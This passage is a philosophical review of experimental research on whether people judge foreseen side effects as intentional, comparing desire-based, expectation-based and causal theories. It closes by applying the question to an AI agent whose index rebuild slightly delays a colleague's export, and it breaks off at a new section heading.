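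- **Lack of reluctance.** The agent was less reluctant to bring the outcome about than we expected. The opposite is "unwillingly".
- **Control.** The agent brought the outcome about by controlling what happened. The opposite is "by luck".

Under all three meanings, the agent must have pursued some goal through an action he consciously planned, and must have either tried to bring about the outcome or known that it might happen.

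Readers choose a meaning of "intentionally" according to what they expect. If they expect the agent to want the outcome, they ask whether he wanted it; if they expect him to be reluctant, they ask whether he was reluctant; and if he could easily have failed, they ask whether he succeeded by luck. Their expectations can be about what this particular agent will feel or about what a decent person ought to feel, and expectations about what a decent person ought to feel usually take priority.

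Readers say Knobe's chairman harmed the environment intentionally because he lacks the reluctance a decent chairman would feel. When he helps the environment instead, readers say he did not do so intentionally, because a decent chairman would want to help and he does not. Ann is reluctant to sadden the children, as she ought to be. The chairman who has complained about the apple tree for years ought to be pleased to see it go, but he says he doesn't care, so he wants it gone less than readers expected.

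The theory can also explain why the wording of the question matters. Malle asked different people different questions about clumsy Jake, who shoots his aunt when his hand slips. Everyone asked whether he intentionally killed her said yes, but only 49% of those asked whether he intentionally hit her heart did, compared with 95% when he was an expert shot. In one of Nadelhoffer's stories, Brown needs a six to win a dice game and rolls one. Only 10% of people said he intentionally rolled a six, while 62.5% said he intentionally won the game. Cova and colleagues think "rolled a six" draws attention to luck, while "won the game" draws attention to what Brown wanted.

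If they are right, at most the first meaning requires a desire, and even there they use "desire" loosely, for any favourable attitude. The second meaning does not require one, since an indifferent agent will count as acting intentionally whenever readers expected him to be reluctant.

#### Whether the rules predict anything

Cova and colleagues criticise Nichols and Ulatowski for giving no rule for which meaning of "intentionally" a story will bring to mind, but they concede that there is arguably no algorithm for working this out with their own three meanings either. In some cases this doesn't matter. By their rules, a story about a psychopath who shoots a stranger from a great distance brings all three meanings to mind, and the psychopath acts intentionally on each of them.

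The difficulty arises when the meanings lead to different answers. Jake wants to win his rifle contest and Brown wants to win his game, and both need luck, but readers seem to focus on luck when asked about the bull's-eye and on desire when asked about winning. Cova and colleagues say that neither consideration always takes priority and that readers rely on whichever is more salient.

Cova and colleagues treat the Nazi law similarly. One would expect a decent businessman to want to break that law, so breaking it indifferently should count as unintentional, yet most people called it intentional. They reply that readers gave little praise or blame, so moral expectations cannot have been strong, and that readers probably expected him to fear trouble with the authorities. They may be right, but they worked out which expectation mattered after seeing the answers. A fairer test would be to ask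 one group what they expect the agent to want, before they learn what he does, and use their replies to predict a second group's answers.

Cova and colleagues did make predictions in advance for an experiment with 200 students, which included a nearly neutral side effect. A patient accepts a treatment for either a deadly disease or an ugly spot on his face, knowing that it will probably have a side effect. The side effect is a better memory, an imperceptible change in blood pressure or worse eyesight. These are the average answers to whether he brought it about intentionally, from −5 ("no") to 5 ("yes"):

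| Reason for treatment | Better memory | Change in blood pressure | Worse eyesight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugly spot | −1.33 | 1.45 | 2.25 |
| Deadly disease | −1.93 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

The treatment affects only the patient, so there is little to blame him for, and he seems to have no reason to want an imperceptible change in blood pressure. Readers still leaned towards calling the change intentional when he was having a spot removed, which is further evidence against the desire requirement. It is not evidence against the idea that costs matter, because readers rated the change as somewhat undesirable (−1.97 on a scale from −5 to 5).

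The results gave less support to the three-meanings theory. Cova and colleagues predicted that the reason for the treatment would matter more when the side effect was bad, because only then would readers expect reluctance and ask about it. But the difference the reason made did not vary significantly between the side effects.

The theory also doesn't cover the most neutral outcomes. Nobody expects Greg to want to run over a plastic bag or to be reluctant to do so, and doing it takes no skill, so none of the three rules applies. Perhaps that is why people disagree so much about him, but this guess is only consistent with the theory and doesn't follow from it.

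### What people think the question is

Laurent, Reich and Skorinko (2021), in *Understanding Side-Effect Intentionality Asymmetries*, look for the ambiguity in the whole question instead of in the word "intentionally". They report four experiments on how people understand questions about intentionally helping and intentionally harming. When a side effect was helpful, people took the question either literally, as asking whether the agent intentionally helped, or as asking why the agent acted. When it was harmful, they took the question as asking whether the agent intentionally acted, knowing that this would lead to harm. These differences in interpretation helped explain their answers.

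Laurent had reached a similar conclusion from earlier surveys of about 1,500 people, described in *The curious case of side effects* (Paeth, 2019). Laurent's explanation is that questions about side effects are strange because they concern something the agent was not trying to achieve, so people answer the part that seems most relevant. In the helpful cases, that is what the agent was trying to do, and in the harmful cases, it is what he knew.

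On this account, "Did the chairman intentionally harm the environment?" means something like "Did he deliberately start the program, knowing it would do harm?" Even someone who thinks intentional action requires a desire can answer "yes", because the chairman wanted to start the program. The harm version would then no longer be a counterexample to the desire requirement. The help version would also no longer count against the foresight claim, because readers who said "no" were answering a stricter question.

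But the best evidence against the desire requirement comes from neutral stories, and Laurent and colleagues mention only helpful and harmful side effects in their account of the four experiments. One could extend their explanation to the fall in New Jersey sales, which is at least bad for the company. It is much less clear which question people have in mind when they read about Joe's cup, though an experimenter could find out by asking them.

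### The German experiments

If the story determines how people understand "intentionally", their answers should vary a lot from one story to another, even when every side effect is bad. *Evidence for the Context Dependence of the Side-Effect Effect* (Lau and Reisenzein, 2016) reports this variation in four experiments with 565 German speakers.

In the first experiment, 320 students read about a minister of education whose new programme will improve the universities but leave many applicants without a place. Only 30% said that he left applicants without a place *absichtlich*, the German for "intentionally". The students also read about a wartime sniper who fires knowing that the muzzle flash will give away his position. About a third said that he revealed his position intentionally, although being spotted is a serious disadvantage to him.

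*Absichtlich* comes from *Absicht*, "intention", so German speakers might simply tend to give the word the motive reading. That cannot be the whole explanation, because most people called the harm intentional when Lau and Reisenzein used Knobe's chairman story in their second experiment. Most respondents in the German household survey did too. In their third experiment, Lau and Reisenzein tried six other stories from earlier research, and again only the chairman story showed a clear effect. In the fourth, they also found the effect in a new story closely modelled on it.

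Lau and Reisenzein counted the effect as present only if more than half of the readers called a bad side effect intentional, and their first three experiments included no good side effects. The 30% figure for the minister therefore does not rule out an asymmetry, because a good side effect might have scored even lower.

The low figures look like good news for the desire requirement, since most students refused to call an undesired outcome intentional. But some of them read about a minister who *welcomed* the outcome, saying that he preferred to have fewer students who could study better. There were two groups of 40 for each attitude, and the shares who said "intentionally" were

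- 30% and 40% when he welcomed the loss of places,
- 37.5% and 32.5% when he did not care, and
- 17.5% and 32.5% when he found it terrible.

Most students said "no" even about the minister who welcomed it. This is compatible with the desire requirement, but it suggests that a missing desire was not the main reason for the other "no" answers.

The students also rated how bad they thought the minister considered the loss of places. On an 11-point scale, the average was about 1.9 for the minister who did not care and about 2.2 for the one who welcomed the loss. Defenders of the desire requirement have long suspected that "I don't care" sounds like approval, and it did to these students. But approval made little difference to whether people said "intentionally", so this result does not help the defenders' case.

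Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, suggest why the chairman might be a special case. People rarely announce that they don't care about helping the environment, since they could just keep quiet, and readers may not take such an odd story entirely seriously. When the researchers asked people for their own examples, the intentional actions tended to have good outcomes, especially for the agent, and the unintentional ones tended to have bad outcomes. People evidently don't think of harmful side effects as typical intentional actions.

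*The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust* (Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues, 2015), however, reports the asymmetry in children aged four and five, and for non-moral as well as moral side effects, which suggests that it is more than a quirk of one story.

### "Knowingly" instead of "intentionally"

Guglielmo and Malle suspected that people who think the chairman harmed the environment knowingly may settle for "intentionally" because a yes-or-no question gives them no way to say "knowingly". In the last two studies of *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, they therefore let people choose between several descriptions. According to Cova, the options were that the chairman "willingly", "knowingly", "intentionally" or "purposefully" harmed the environment. Asked for the most accurate description, 86% chose "knowingly" and 1% chose "intentionally".

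Guglielmo and Malle concluded that people rarely see a bad side effect as intentional once they can describe it another way. If so, the most famous counterexample to the desire requirement fails, because the people who told Knobe that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally mostly meant that he did so knowingly.

But people can choose one description as the most accurate without rejecting the others. Someone who says that "she sprinted" describes a race better than "she moved" does not deny that the runner moved. The 86% may have chosen "knowingly" because the chairman's knowledge is the most obvious thing about him, and still have thought "intentionally" was true.

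Cova tested the method by rewriting the story so that harming the environment was a *means* to the chairman's goal. Most philosophical accounts of intentional action imply that he harms it intentionally in this version, but people still rarely chose "intentionally". Cova concludes that either the method is unreliable or philosophers need a very different theory, in which people do not intentionally bring about even the means to their goals.

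A defender of the desire requirement should prefer the first option. In Cova's version the harm is a means, and people want a means for the sake of the goal. The desire is therefore present, and Malle and Knobe's own model would count the harm as intentional. If the choice of descriptions gives the wrong answer there, the 1% figure from the original story cannot be trusted. The ordinary question does better on the same check. When Lau and Reisenzein rewrote their stories to make the side effect a means or a separate goal, people were much more willing to call it intentional.

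### Saying "intentionally" to blame someone

If Adams and Steadman are right that people call the harm intentional only to avoid excusing the chairman, "intentionally" can have a single strict meaning. People's beliefs about which actions are intentional could then fit the desire requirement, even though what they say contradicts it.

Malle objected that Knobe's participants did not need to use "intentionally" to express blame, because Knobe had also asked them to rate it. To test whether people use the word this way, Knobe first gave them a story, suggested by Mele, about a drunk driver who kills a family of five. Nearly everyone (96%) said that the driver killed them unintentionally, and they rated his blame at 5.3 out of 6 on average. Having just blamed someone heavily for an unintentional killing, people should have felt less need to use "intentionally" as a reproach. But when they then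 read about clumsy Jake, 84% said that he killed his aunt intentionally, compared with 76% in the earlier experiment without the driver.

That experiment was about a goal rather than a side effect, and Malle thought a stronger intervention might be needed, such as asking people to play a juror who assigns blame or a psychologist who assesses mental states. Another problem for the view is that blame does not explain the asymmetry in the New Jersey sales.

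#### The attempt to cancel the effect

If people say "intentionally" only to convey blame, we should expect them to stop using the word this way once they can express the blame directly. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood (2021) thought that earlier tests had failed because they did not let people condemn the chairman strongly enough. They asked readers of the harm story how much they agreed that he did not intentionally harm the environment, but that he knowingly harmed it, was morally responsible and should be blamed. Other readers rated only the statement that the chairman did not intentionally harm (or help) the environment.

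The simple statements produced the usual asymmetry, but people tended to agree with the long one. Their ratings of it did not differ significantly from those of people asked whether the chairman did not intentionally *help* the environment. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that the asymmetry disappears when readers can condemn the chairman in another way.

Sytsma and colleagues doubted that people who agreed with the long statement accepted every part of it. In their first study, 67 people ranked four statements that differed on whether the chairman acted intentionally and on whether he acted knowingly and was to blame. Participants could therefore blame him whether or not they thought he acted intentionally. Yet 52% ranked first the statement that he acted intentionally and was to blame, and only 21% ranked Lindauer and Southwood's statement first.

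In the second study, 50 people rated all four statements and another 200 rated one each. If people were using "intentionally" to convey blame, they should have agreed less that the chairman acted intentionally when they could also rate the alternatives, but the two groups gave nearly the same ratings. In the third study, 54 people first rated whether he was knowing, responsible and blameworthy, and then whether he harmed the environment intentionally. They still tended to agree that he did, and none of them accepted that he was knowing, responsible and blameworthy while rejecting that he acted intentionally.

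The samples are small, and Sytsma and colleagues recruited them through an advertisement for a free personality test. Still, Adams and Steadman's view predicts that many people in the third study would blame the chairman and deny that he acted intentionally, but nobody did both. The desire requirement needs a better defence than the idea that people are only pretending when they call the harm intentional.

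### People who agree with both

In the second study, half of the 50 people who rated all four statements agreed both with the statement that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and was to blame, and with the statement that he did not harm it intentionally but was to blame. Sytsma and colleagues call this result puzzling. People were not just agreeing with everything, because only 10% agreed with both the first statement and the statement that he neither harmed it intentionally nor was to blame.

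One explanation is that "but" changes how people understand "intentionally". In "Sarah's not a philosopher, but she's extremely intelligent", "but" suggests a contrast between two things that might otherwise go together. Likewise, "not intentionally, but knowingly" may lead people to think of a narrow sense of "intentionally" that requires the agent to desire the outcome or choose it as a means. In the other statement, they may have in mind a wide sense, in which it is enough to act knowingly and be responsible and blameworthy.

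A second possibility is that people heard the denial as "not *just* intentionally", as when someone says that Jane didn't make dinner but prepared a feast. Sytsma and colleagues disagree among themselves about how plausible this is. Some readers may also have agreed with Lindauer and Southwood's statement because they thought most of it was right. It contains three claims that most readers accept (he knew, he was responsible and he should be blamed) and one that they may reject.

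If the first explanation is correct, many people can use both senses almost at once, so a split vote need not mean that people have different concepts. Knobe (2026) argues similarly in *Conflicting Intuitions* that on long-standing philosophical questions such as free will, people often feel drawn to both answers and then have to choose one. He limits the argument to such questions, so it is only suggestive about "intentionally".

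The desire requirement could be true of the narrow sense of "intentionally." But if researchers identify that sense as the one in which people require a desire or a means, then people who use it require one or the other by definition. The claim would be informative only if researchers had an independent way to tell which sense a person has in mind.

The wide sense does not fit the neutral stories well either. Sytsma and colleagues describe it as involving blame, and hardly anybody blames Joe for his cup or Susan for the New Jersey sales, yet many people called both intentional. Nichols and Ulatowski's foreknowledge reading covers these answers better because it does not involve blame, but it does not explain why more than half of the readers did not apply it to the cup.

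## Theories that replace desire with something weaker

Theorists who think "intentionally" has several meanings need to explain when people use each one, and no one has yet done so convincingly. Other theorists think the word has one meaning, which the desire requirement gets slightly wrong. They agree with defenders of that requirement that people's answers depend on how the agent feels about the outcome, but they don't think the agent has to favour it. On their theories, an indifferent agent, and sometimes a reluctant one, can bring about an outcome intentionally.

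### An attitude above the expected level

Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, think that words such as "intentionally" work in a similar way to "cold". People call coffee at 20°C cold, but not beer at 20°C, because they compare each drink with the temperature it ought to have. As Cova explains their theory, an agent's attitude towards an outcome lies on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour, and people call the outcome intentional if the attitude is above a default point. That point depends partly on the attitude they think the agent ought to have.

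The default is below indifference for harming the environment and above it for helping, so the indifferent chairman is above the default for harming and below the one for helping. Ann is so reluctant to sadden the children that she is below even the low default for harm. On this theory, people expect something like a desire when the outcome is good, but not when it is bad.

If the default moves in this way, other words for favouring an outcome should show the same asymmetry. Pettit and Knobe asked 37 students whether the chairman "decided" to harm or help the environment. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), the averages were 4.6 for harm and 2.7 for help. Another 62 students read about an assistant manager at a coffee chain who argues for a new procedure because it will raise profits. In one version the procedure also means more work for the employees, which will make them unhappy,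 and in the other it means less work, which will make them happy. Students asked whether the manager was "in favour of" this side effect gave averages of 3.8 for more work and 2.6 for less.

Pettit and Knobe think "intentionally" stands out among these words only because people's answers about neutral side effects are near the midpoint, so a shift in either direction moves the answer across it. This fits Joe's cup and Greg's plastic bag fairly well. It fits the fall in New Jersey sales, which most people called intentional, only if something besides morality moves the default. Cova therefore suggests that the default depends on everything people expect of the agent, including what someone in his position would probably prefer. A manager who doesn't care about losing sales is less opposed to the loss than most managers would be, so his attitude is above the default.

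Hindriks objects instead that whether somebody acted intentionally ought to depend on that person's state of mind, but on this theory it depends partly on the morals of whoever is judging. Cova gives an example, devised with Paul Egré, that makes this seem less strange. A fire breaks out in a school with ten children in it, and five die and five survive. Most people agree that many children died and deny that many survived. They presumably know the numbers are equal, but morality has changed how many children are enough for "many". It could similarly change how much an agent has to favour an outcome to count as bringing it about intentionally, without changing what people think is going on in the agent's head.

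### Deep values

Sripada distinguishes desires, which are usually temporary and concern a particular action, from deeper attitudes, which are stable and general. In his example, someone can be against trade unions for years without wanting to do anything to one. On his theory, people are more likely to call an outcome intentional when it agrees with the agent's deeper attitudes. A chairman who says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment sounds as if he has contempt for it. Harming the environment agrees with that attitude and helping it does not, even if he desires neither.

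His experiment with the three versions of Beta gives the theory some support, since people rated the harming chairman as clearly opposed to Beta in every version but were unsure whether he desired the harm. But in his mediation analysis, deeper attitudes explained people's answers only a little better than desires did, accounting for about 2 percentage points more of the variance for the charity and 1 for the chemical company, though 10 more for the abortion clinic.

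The theory has more trouble with neutral losses. A chairman who cares only about profit is presumably against lower sales, yet most people say he lowered sales in New Jersey intentionally. The theory also predicts the opposite of what people say about the apple trees, because the chairman who hates his tree is the one whose deep attitude agrees with its removal.

### Acting despite a reason not to

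Hindriks starts from what the agent should have taken into account. The expected harm to the environment is a reason against starting the program, whether or not the chairman gives it any weight. The chairman believes at some level that it is a reason, but he does not care and goes ahead. According to Hindriks, ignoring a reason against acting is enough for the chairman to harm the environment intentionally, but ignoring a reason in favour is not enough for him to help it intentionally.

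Hindriks connects this difference to responsibility. People blame someone who merely ignores a harm, but they praise only someone who acts for the sake of the good outcome. A word with the same asymmetry is useful, and Hindriks thinks "intentionally" is that word. The theory also explains why people say the businessman breaks the Nazi law intentionally, since he sees the law as a reason not to make the changes and ignores it.

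Hindriks presents his theory as an extension of Bratman's and summarises it in a footnote. Roughly, an agent brings about an effect intentionally if she likes it, dislikes it, or should dislike it but doesn't. The dislike condition covers Susan, who accepts lower sales in New Jersey, and the chairman who is attached to his apple tree, because both mind the outcome but decide that the benefit is worth it.

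Ann does the same. She dislikes making the children sad but decides that getting rid of the mosquitoes is worth it, so according to the footnote she should count as making them sad intentionally. Most people say she does not. Hindriks replies that Ann does not ignore the reason against filling in the pond. That explains why she doesn't count as someone who should dislike the effect but doesn't, but not why disliking the effect makes it intentional in Susan's case and not in Ann's. Hindriks could say that dislike counts only when the bad effect is not a moral one, but he would then need separate rules for moral and neutral cases, which a single-concept theory was supposed to avoid.

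### Whether the agent could have chosen otherwise

Readers may be asking only whether the agent could have chosen differently. Ndubuisi and Byrne (2013), in *Intentionality and choice*, propose that a harmful side effect puts the agent in a dilemma. The chairman has to choose between profits and the environment, so readers easily imagine him turning the program down. When the program helps the environment, he has nothing to weigh, and readers don't think he had much of a choice. On this theory, his feelings about the environment matter little.

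They tested part of the idea with two versions of a company story. In one, the chairman switches to a new program, and in the other he stays with the old one. In both, he says that he has "no desire to affect the environment". Some students read a similar story about funding for a parenting programme. People tend to see inaction as less of a choice, so the asymmetry between harm and help should shrink when the chairman stays with the old program. The asymmetry was significant for action (p = 0.035) but not for inaction (p = 0.23).

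This is weak evidence, because the analysis covered only 36 students, and finding one result significant and another non-significant does not show that the two differ. The students also judged the harm about as intentional when the chairman did nothing as when he acted, although the theory implies his inaction should have seemed less like a choice.

An earlier experiment by Ndubuisi and Byrne raises another problem for their view. Thirty students read about a program that would increase a company's profits and also either harm or help a rival's profits. They considered harming the rival more intentional than helping it. This supports Ndubuisi and Byrne's claim that the asymmetry does not require a side effect of greater moral importance than the goal. But harming a rival's profits hardly puts a chairman in a dilemma, and if either version should make him hesitate, it is the one where he helps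 the rival.

Cases in which the agent really does face a dilemma are a bigger problem for these theories. The city planner feels terrible that his clean-up will put people out of work. He is clearly choosing between two things he values, and readers can easily imagine him choosing differently, but most of them still deny that he increased joblessness intentionally.

### Attitudes as causes

Quillien and German also think that people imagine how things might have gone differently, but in these alternatives the agent's attitude varies. On their theory, an agent did something intentionally if her attitude towards it caused it in the way that attitudes normally cause actions.

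The normal-way condition excludes cases like the following. A king's advisers attach a sensor to his head, read from it that he would favour a bridge, and build one without asking him. His attitude caused the bridge to be built, but he never decided anything, so he did not build it intentionally. By contrast, when Anne opens a window to let in sunlight, her attitude towards the sunlight leads her to choose to open it.

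An attitude, on this account, is the value an agent places on an outcome, which can be negative, zero or, when she desires it, positive. Quillien and German assume that people understand one another's choices roughly as an economist would. The agent works out the expected utility of each action, which is the value of its possible outcomes weighted by how likely she thinks they are:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

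Here P is the agent's estimate of the probability that the action will lead to the outcome, U is the value she places on the outcome, and the sum is over all possible outcomes. She is more likely to choose an action with a higher expected utility.

Suppose the chairman is certain of both effects, values the profits at 10 and the harm at −1, and gets 0 if he does nothing. (The figures here and in the worked examples below are hypothetical and do not come from Quillien and German.) The program has an expected utility of 9, so he starts it. If he valued the harm at −15, the expected utility would be −5 and he would refuse. He does not desire the harm in either case, but whether it happens depends on how much he minds it.

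#### How too little opposition becomes a cause

This dependence is not enough, because people don't see everything an event depends on as its cause. A forest fire depends on the oxygen in the air as much as on the lightning that started it, but people say that the lightning caused the fire. Quillien and German explain this with Quillien's earlier theory of causal judgment. In this theory, people who think about why something happened imagine other ways things could have gone, and they consider one thing a cause of another to the extent that the two are correlated across these alternatives. Oxygen is present in nearly all the alternatives, including the many in which nothing burns, so its correlation with fire is low.

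When people imagine alternatives to what happened, they tend to replace what is abnormal with what is normal, which includes what is right as well as what is usual. If one car runs a red light and hits another, people imagine the first car stopping rather than the second waiting at a green light.

The chairman's attitude is abnormal because people expect him to care about the environment, so they imagine him caring more than he does. In many of these alternatives, he turns the program down and the environment is not harmed. His lack of concern therefore seems to have caused the harm, and people say he harmed the environment intentionally. In the help version, they also imagine him caring more, but he still starts the program. His attitude makes no difference to the outcome, so people say he did not help intentionally.

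#### A worked example

Let *p* be the share of imagined alternatives in which the agent's attitude lets the act go ahead. Let *q* be the share in which some independent condition holds, such as the program working as planned. If the outcome occurs only when both are in place, the correlation between "the attitude lets the act go ahead" and "the outcome occurs" is

r = √[ *q*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *pq*) ]

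Suppose a normal chairman would allow a harmful program in only 30% of the alternatives, and the independent condition holds in 90%. The harm then occurs in 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of them. The formula gives the chairman's attitude a score of √(0.63 / 0.73), or about 0.93. Swapping *p* and *q* gives the score for the independent condition, which is only about 0.20. The chairman's attitude, with its higher score, is like the lightning, while the program's working as planned is like the oxygen.

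| Side effect | Attitude lets the act go ahead | Condition holds | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 30% | 90% | 0.93 |
| A neutral cost | 80% | 90% | 0.80 |
| A free gain | 100% | 90% | 0 |

Most people would accept a small cost to get what they want, so the agent's attitude lets the act go ahead in 80% of the alternatives. The correlation is still high, because in the other 20% the cost puts him off and never arises. This is how the theory can explain why people call a neutral loss intentional when nobody is to blame and the agent does not want it. A free gain never puts anyone off, so the attitude changes nothing. (Strictly speaking, a correlation is undefined when one of the two things never varies, but *r* falls to 0 as *p* approaches 100%.)

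#### Anne and the chairman

In their first study, Quillien and German used 19 short sentences about a woman called Anne, adapted from Malle and Knobe's rating study. Anne sweats, gets into Princeton, waters her plants and steals a pound of peaches, among other things. Half of the 195 participants rated how intentional each event was, and the other half rated how much it depended on whether Anne wanted it to happen. Across the 19 sentences, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.96.

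That is a very close match, but someone who thinks desire is necessary would have expected much the same result, because people normally water plants because they want to and sweat whether they want to or not. Hardly any of the sentences describe something Anne foresaw but did not want, so the study cannot show whether a neutral or negative attitude is enough for people to call an action intentional.

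Study 4 deals with such a case. Quillien and German gave 198 people the harm or the help version of the chairman story. They first asked how far people agreed that the chairman's not caring about the environment *caused* it to be harmed or helped, and then whether he had harmed or helped it intentionally. These are the averages on a scale from 1 to 9:

| | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| His not caring caused it | 7.23 | 4.42 |
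| He did it intentionally | 7.26 | 3.06 |

As predicted, people considered the chairman's indifference much more of a cause when he harmed the environment. They could agree without attributing a desire to him, because the statement describes him as not caring. But the match is looser than in Study 1. The gap between harm and help is 2.81 points for causation and 4.20 for intentionality. The help figure for causation is also only a little below the midpoint of 5, though the theory implies that his attitude made no difference in that case. Quillien and German also concede that one could have guessed the result without their theory, since judgments about knowledge and about being in favour of something show similar asymmetries.

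#### A committee vote

In Study 5, Quillien and German tested a much less obvious prediction, that breaking a norm would sometimes make an action seem less intentional. Most explanations of the side-effect asymmetry that mention norms imply that breaking one makes an action seem more intentional.

A two-person committee decides on a professor's request for new computers. Mr A almost always votes yes and Mr B almost always votes no, but this time both vote yes, and the professor gets her computers. In one version of the case, approval requires both votes, and in the other it requires only one. Mr B's vote breaks only a statistical norm, in that it is unusual for him.

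Mr A nearly always votes yes, so when both votes are necessary, the result depends on Mr B. When one vote is enough, Mr A's yes usually secures approval, and Mr B's vote rarely matters. In a hypothetical case, Mr A supports the request in 90% of the imagined alternatives and Mr B in 10%. If both must agree, the correlation between vote and approval is about 0.94 for Mr B and 0.10 for Mr A. If one vote is enough, the figures are reversed.

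About a third of the 199 people recruited failed a check of their attention or understanding, which left roughly 130. They rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each man intentionally gave the professor new computers and that his wanting her to have them caused her to get them:

| | Mr A (usual yes) | Mr B (unusual yes) |
|---|---|---|
| Both votes needed: intentional | 5.22 | 5.67 |
| Both votes needed: cause | 4.58 | 5.57 |
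| One vote enough: intentional | 5.39 | 4.83 |
| One vote enough: cause | 4.95 | 4.20 |

The effect of the unusual vote reverses for both intentionality and causation. Uttich and Lombrozo's idea that breaking a norm reveals more about what someone wants does not explain this, because participants rated Mr B's vote as more informative about whether the request mattered to the man who cast it in both versions, by about the same amount.

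This is the best evidence for the causal theory, although the differences in intentionality are only about half a point and everyone's ratings are on the "yes" side. It also does not concern a side effect, since the purpose of voting yes is to give the professor her computers. Study 5 supports the claim that intentionality judgments depend on what the agent's attitude caused, but support for the further claim that the attitude need not be a desire would have to come from the chairman case.

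Quillien and German tested whether people hear a question about causes as a question about intentions, which would by itself make the two sets of ratings agree. They wrote a story that, like the one about the king, should draw different answers to the two questions. The employees of a company have chips in their heads, to which the air conditioning responds. In the version where an employee has to make a request in thought, the average ratings were 5.22 for "the room got cooler because he wanted it to" and 5.26 for "he intentionally made it cooler". In the version where the chip detects the wish by itself, they were 4.64 and 3.15. People can evidently agree that somebody's wish caused something while doubting that he did it intentionally.

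#### Luck

In *Luck and intentional action*, Quillien uses the theory to explain why people give little credit for lucky successes. A strong cause has to be robust, meaning it would still have had its effect if the circumstances had been slightly different. Clumsy Jake's wish to hit the bull's-eye is not a robust cause, because in most alternatives he has the same wish and misses. Suppose Jake wants to hit the target and shoots in half of the alternatives. The formula above gives a correlation of about 0.95 if he hits it in 95% of those, and about 0.16 if he hits it in 5%.

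Quillien gave 198 people all four of Knobe's stories about Jake, in which he is either skilled or clumsy and shoots at either a target or his aunt. On a scale from 1 to 7, skill raised the average intentionality rating from 5.19 to 6.65. It also raised agreement, from 5.35 to 6.56, that the outcome happened because Jake wanted it to. Skill affected both ratings less when he shot his aunt.

Other researchers attribute the effect of luck to whether the agent knows how to perform the action, or to how much he raises its chances of success. Quillien also asked about both factors. Judgments of causation predicted intentionality best (a standardised coefficient of 0.46), followed by know-how (0.33) and raising the chances (0.14). In another analysis, causal judgments accounted for 64% of the effect of skill. Quillien points out that this figure assumes people judge causation before intentionality,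 which the analysis cannot establish.

The theory also suggests why people say that Brown intentionally won his dice game but not that he intentionally rolled a six. Quillien discusses a similar example. Joan wants to kill Bill and pulls a lever that opens one of ten boxes at random. Box eight, which contains poison, opens, and Bill dies. People tend to say that Joan killed Bill intentionally but not that she opened box eight intentionally. If she had not wanted Bill dead, she would have left the lever alone and he would have lived. But if she had wanted to open box three instead, she would still have pulled the lever, and box eight might still have opened. An experiment on pairs of this kind partly supported this explanation.

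Quillien admits that current models of causal judgment do not easily explain why most people say that Fred, who prevents a nuclear explosion by luckily guessing a ten-digit code, does so intentionally. The agents in the luck paper's stories also want the outcome, so the paper supports the causal part of the theory but does not test whether an attitude weaker than desire is enough.

### How the theories do on five cases

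The table gives each theory's most natural prediction about whether people will say "intentionally". The dollar is probably a means rather than a side effect, but a general theory should cover means too. In the apple tree cases, "hated" and "loved" describe how the chairman felt about the tree before the company cut it down.

| | Chairman harms | Extra dollar | Free cup | Ann's pond | Apple trees |
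|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people said | Yes (82%) | Yes (95%) | Split (45% yes) | No (28% yes) | Hated: no. Loved: yes |
| Pettit and Knobe, moral default only | Yes | Near the middle (fails) | Near the middle | No | Hated more than loved (fails) |
| The same, with Cova's wider expectations | Yes | Yes | Leans no | No | Hated: no. Loved: yes |
| Sripada | Yes | No (fails) | Unclear | No | Hated: yes. Loved: no (fails) |
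| Hindriks | Yes | Yes | No (misses the 45%) | Yes (fails) | Yes for both (fails on hated) |
| Ndubuisi and Byrne | Yes | Yes | No (misses the 45%) | Yes (fails) | Hated: no. Loved: yes |
| Quillien and German | Yes | Yes | No (misses the 45%) | No, but fails on the indifferent Ann | Hated: no. Loved: yes |

Every theory explains people's judgments about the chairman, but most were first proposed to do that, so the apple tree cases are more informative. The causal theory explains why people attribute more desire to the chairman who hates his tree, yet judge its removal less intentional. He would have approved the building even if he had liked the tree a little, so his hatred made no difference to the decision. The other chairman might well have kept his tree if he had been slightly more attached to it.

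Cova's version of the expected-attitude theory has the best row in the table, but it has the same unfair advantage as the three-meanings theory. Nobody measured what readers expected of Joe or of the two chairmen, so a defender can assume whichever expectations fit the results. The causal theory leaves similar room to choose which alternatives people imagine, though Quillien and German used it to make a surprising prediction about the committee before they had the results.

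Ann's case raises a problem for the causal theory that doesn't appear in the original version of her story. There, the regretful Ann feels as she should, so readers have no reason to imagine her feeling differently, and the theory correctly predicts a "no". Under the theory, readers of the indifferent version should imagine a more caring Ann in her place. But the original story shows that a more caring Ann fills in the pond too, so the children end up sad whatever her attitude is. The theory therefore predicts a "no" for both versions, while Cova's readers rated the indifferent Ann well above the regretful one. They may have imagined that someone who cared would have found another way to deal with the mosquitoes, but the original Ann cares a great deal and does not find one.

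Most of the theories handle the free cup case worst, because they predict a fairly clear "no" where people are evenly divided. The causal theory could allow for the division, because the correlation rises steeply once an attitude makes any difference. With the independent condition still at 90%, the correlation is 0 if Joe would accept the souvenir cup in every alternative, about 0.29 if he would refuse it in 1% of them, and about 0.56 if he would refuse it in 5%. Readers could then say "yes" if they briefly imagine Joe asking for a plain cup, and "no" if they don't. Researchers would have to ask them what they imagined, because otherwise the theory could accommodate almost any split.

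## What this means for an AI system's known side effects

Like Bratman's runner, an AI system that plans its own work may predict that an action will have some effect, gain nothing from that effect and act anyway. Whoever reports what happened then has to decide whether to say that the system intended the effect.

In a low-stakes example, a language model working as an AI agent, carrying out tasks on a company's computers, has to rebuild a search index on a shared server. It notes in its written reasoning that the rebuild will delay a colleague's routine data export by ten minutes. Nobody needs the export until the next day. The agent starts the rebuild, and the export finishes ten minutes late.

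Computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of intention that apply to an agent like this. Most count an outcome as intended only if it gave the agent a reason to act. One, from criminal law, also counts outcomes that the agent merely expected.

### Intention as a reason for acting

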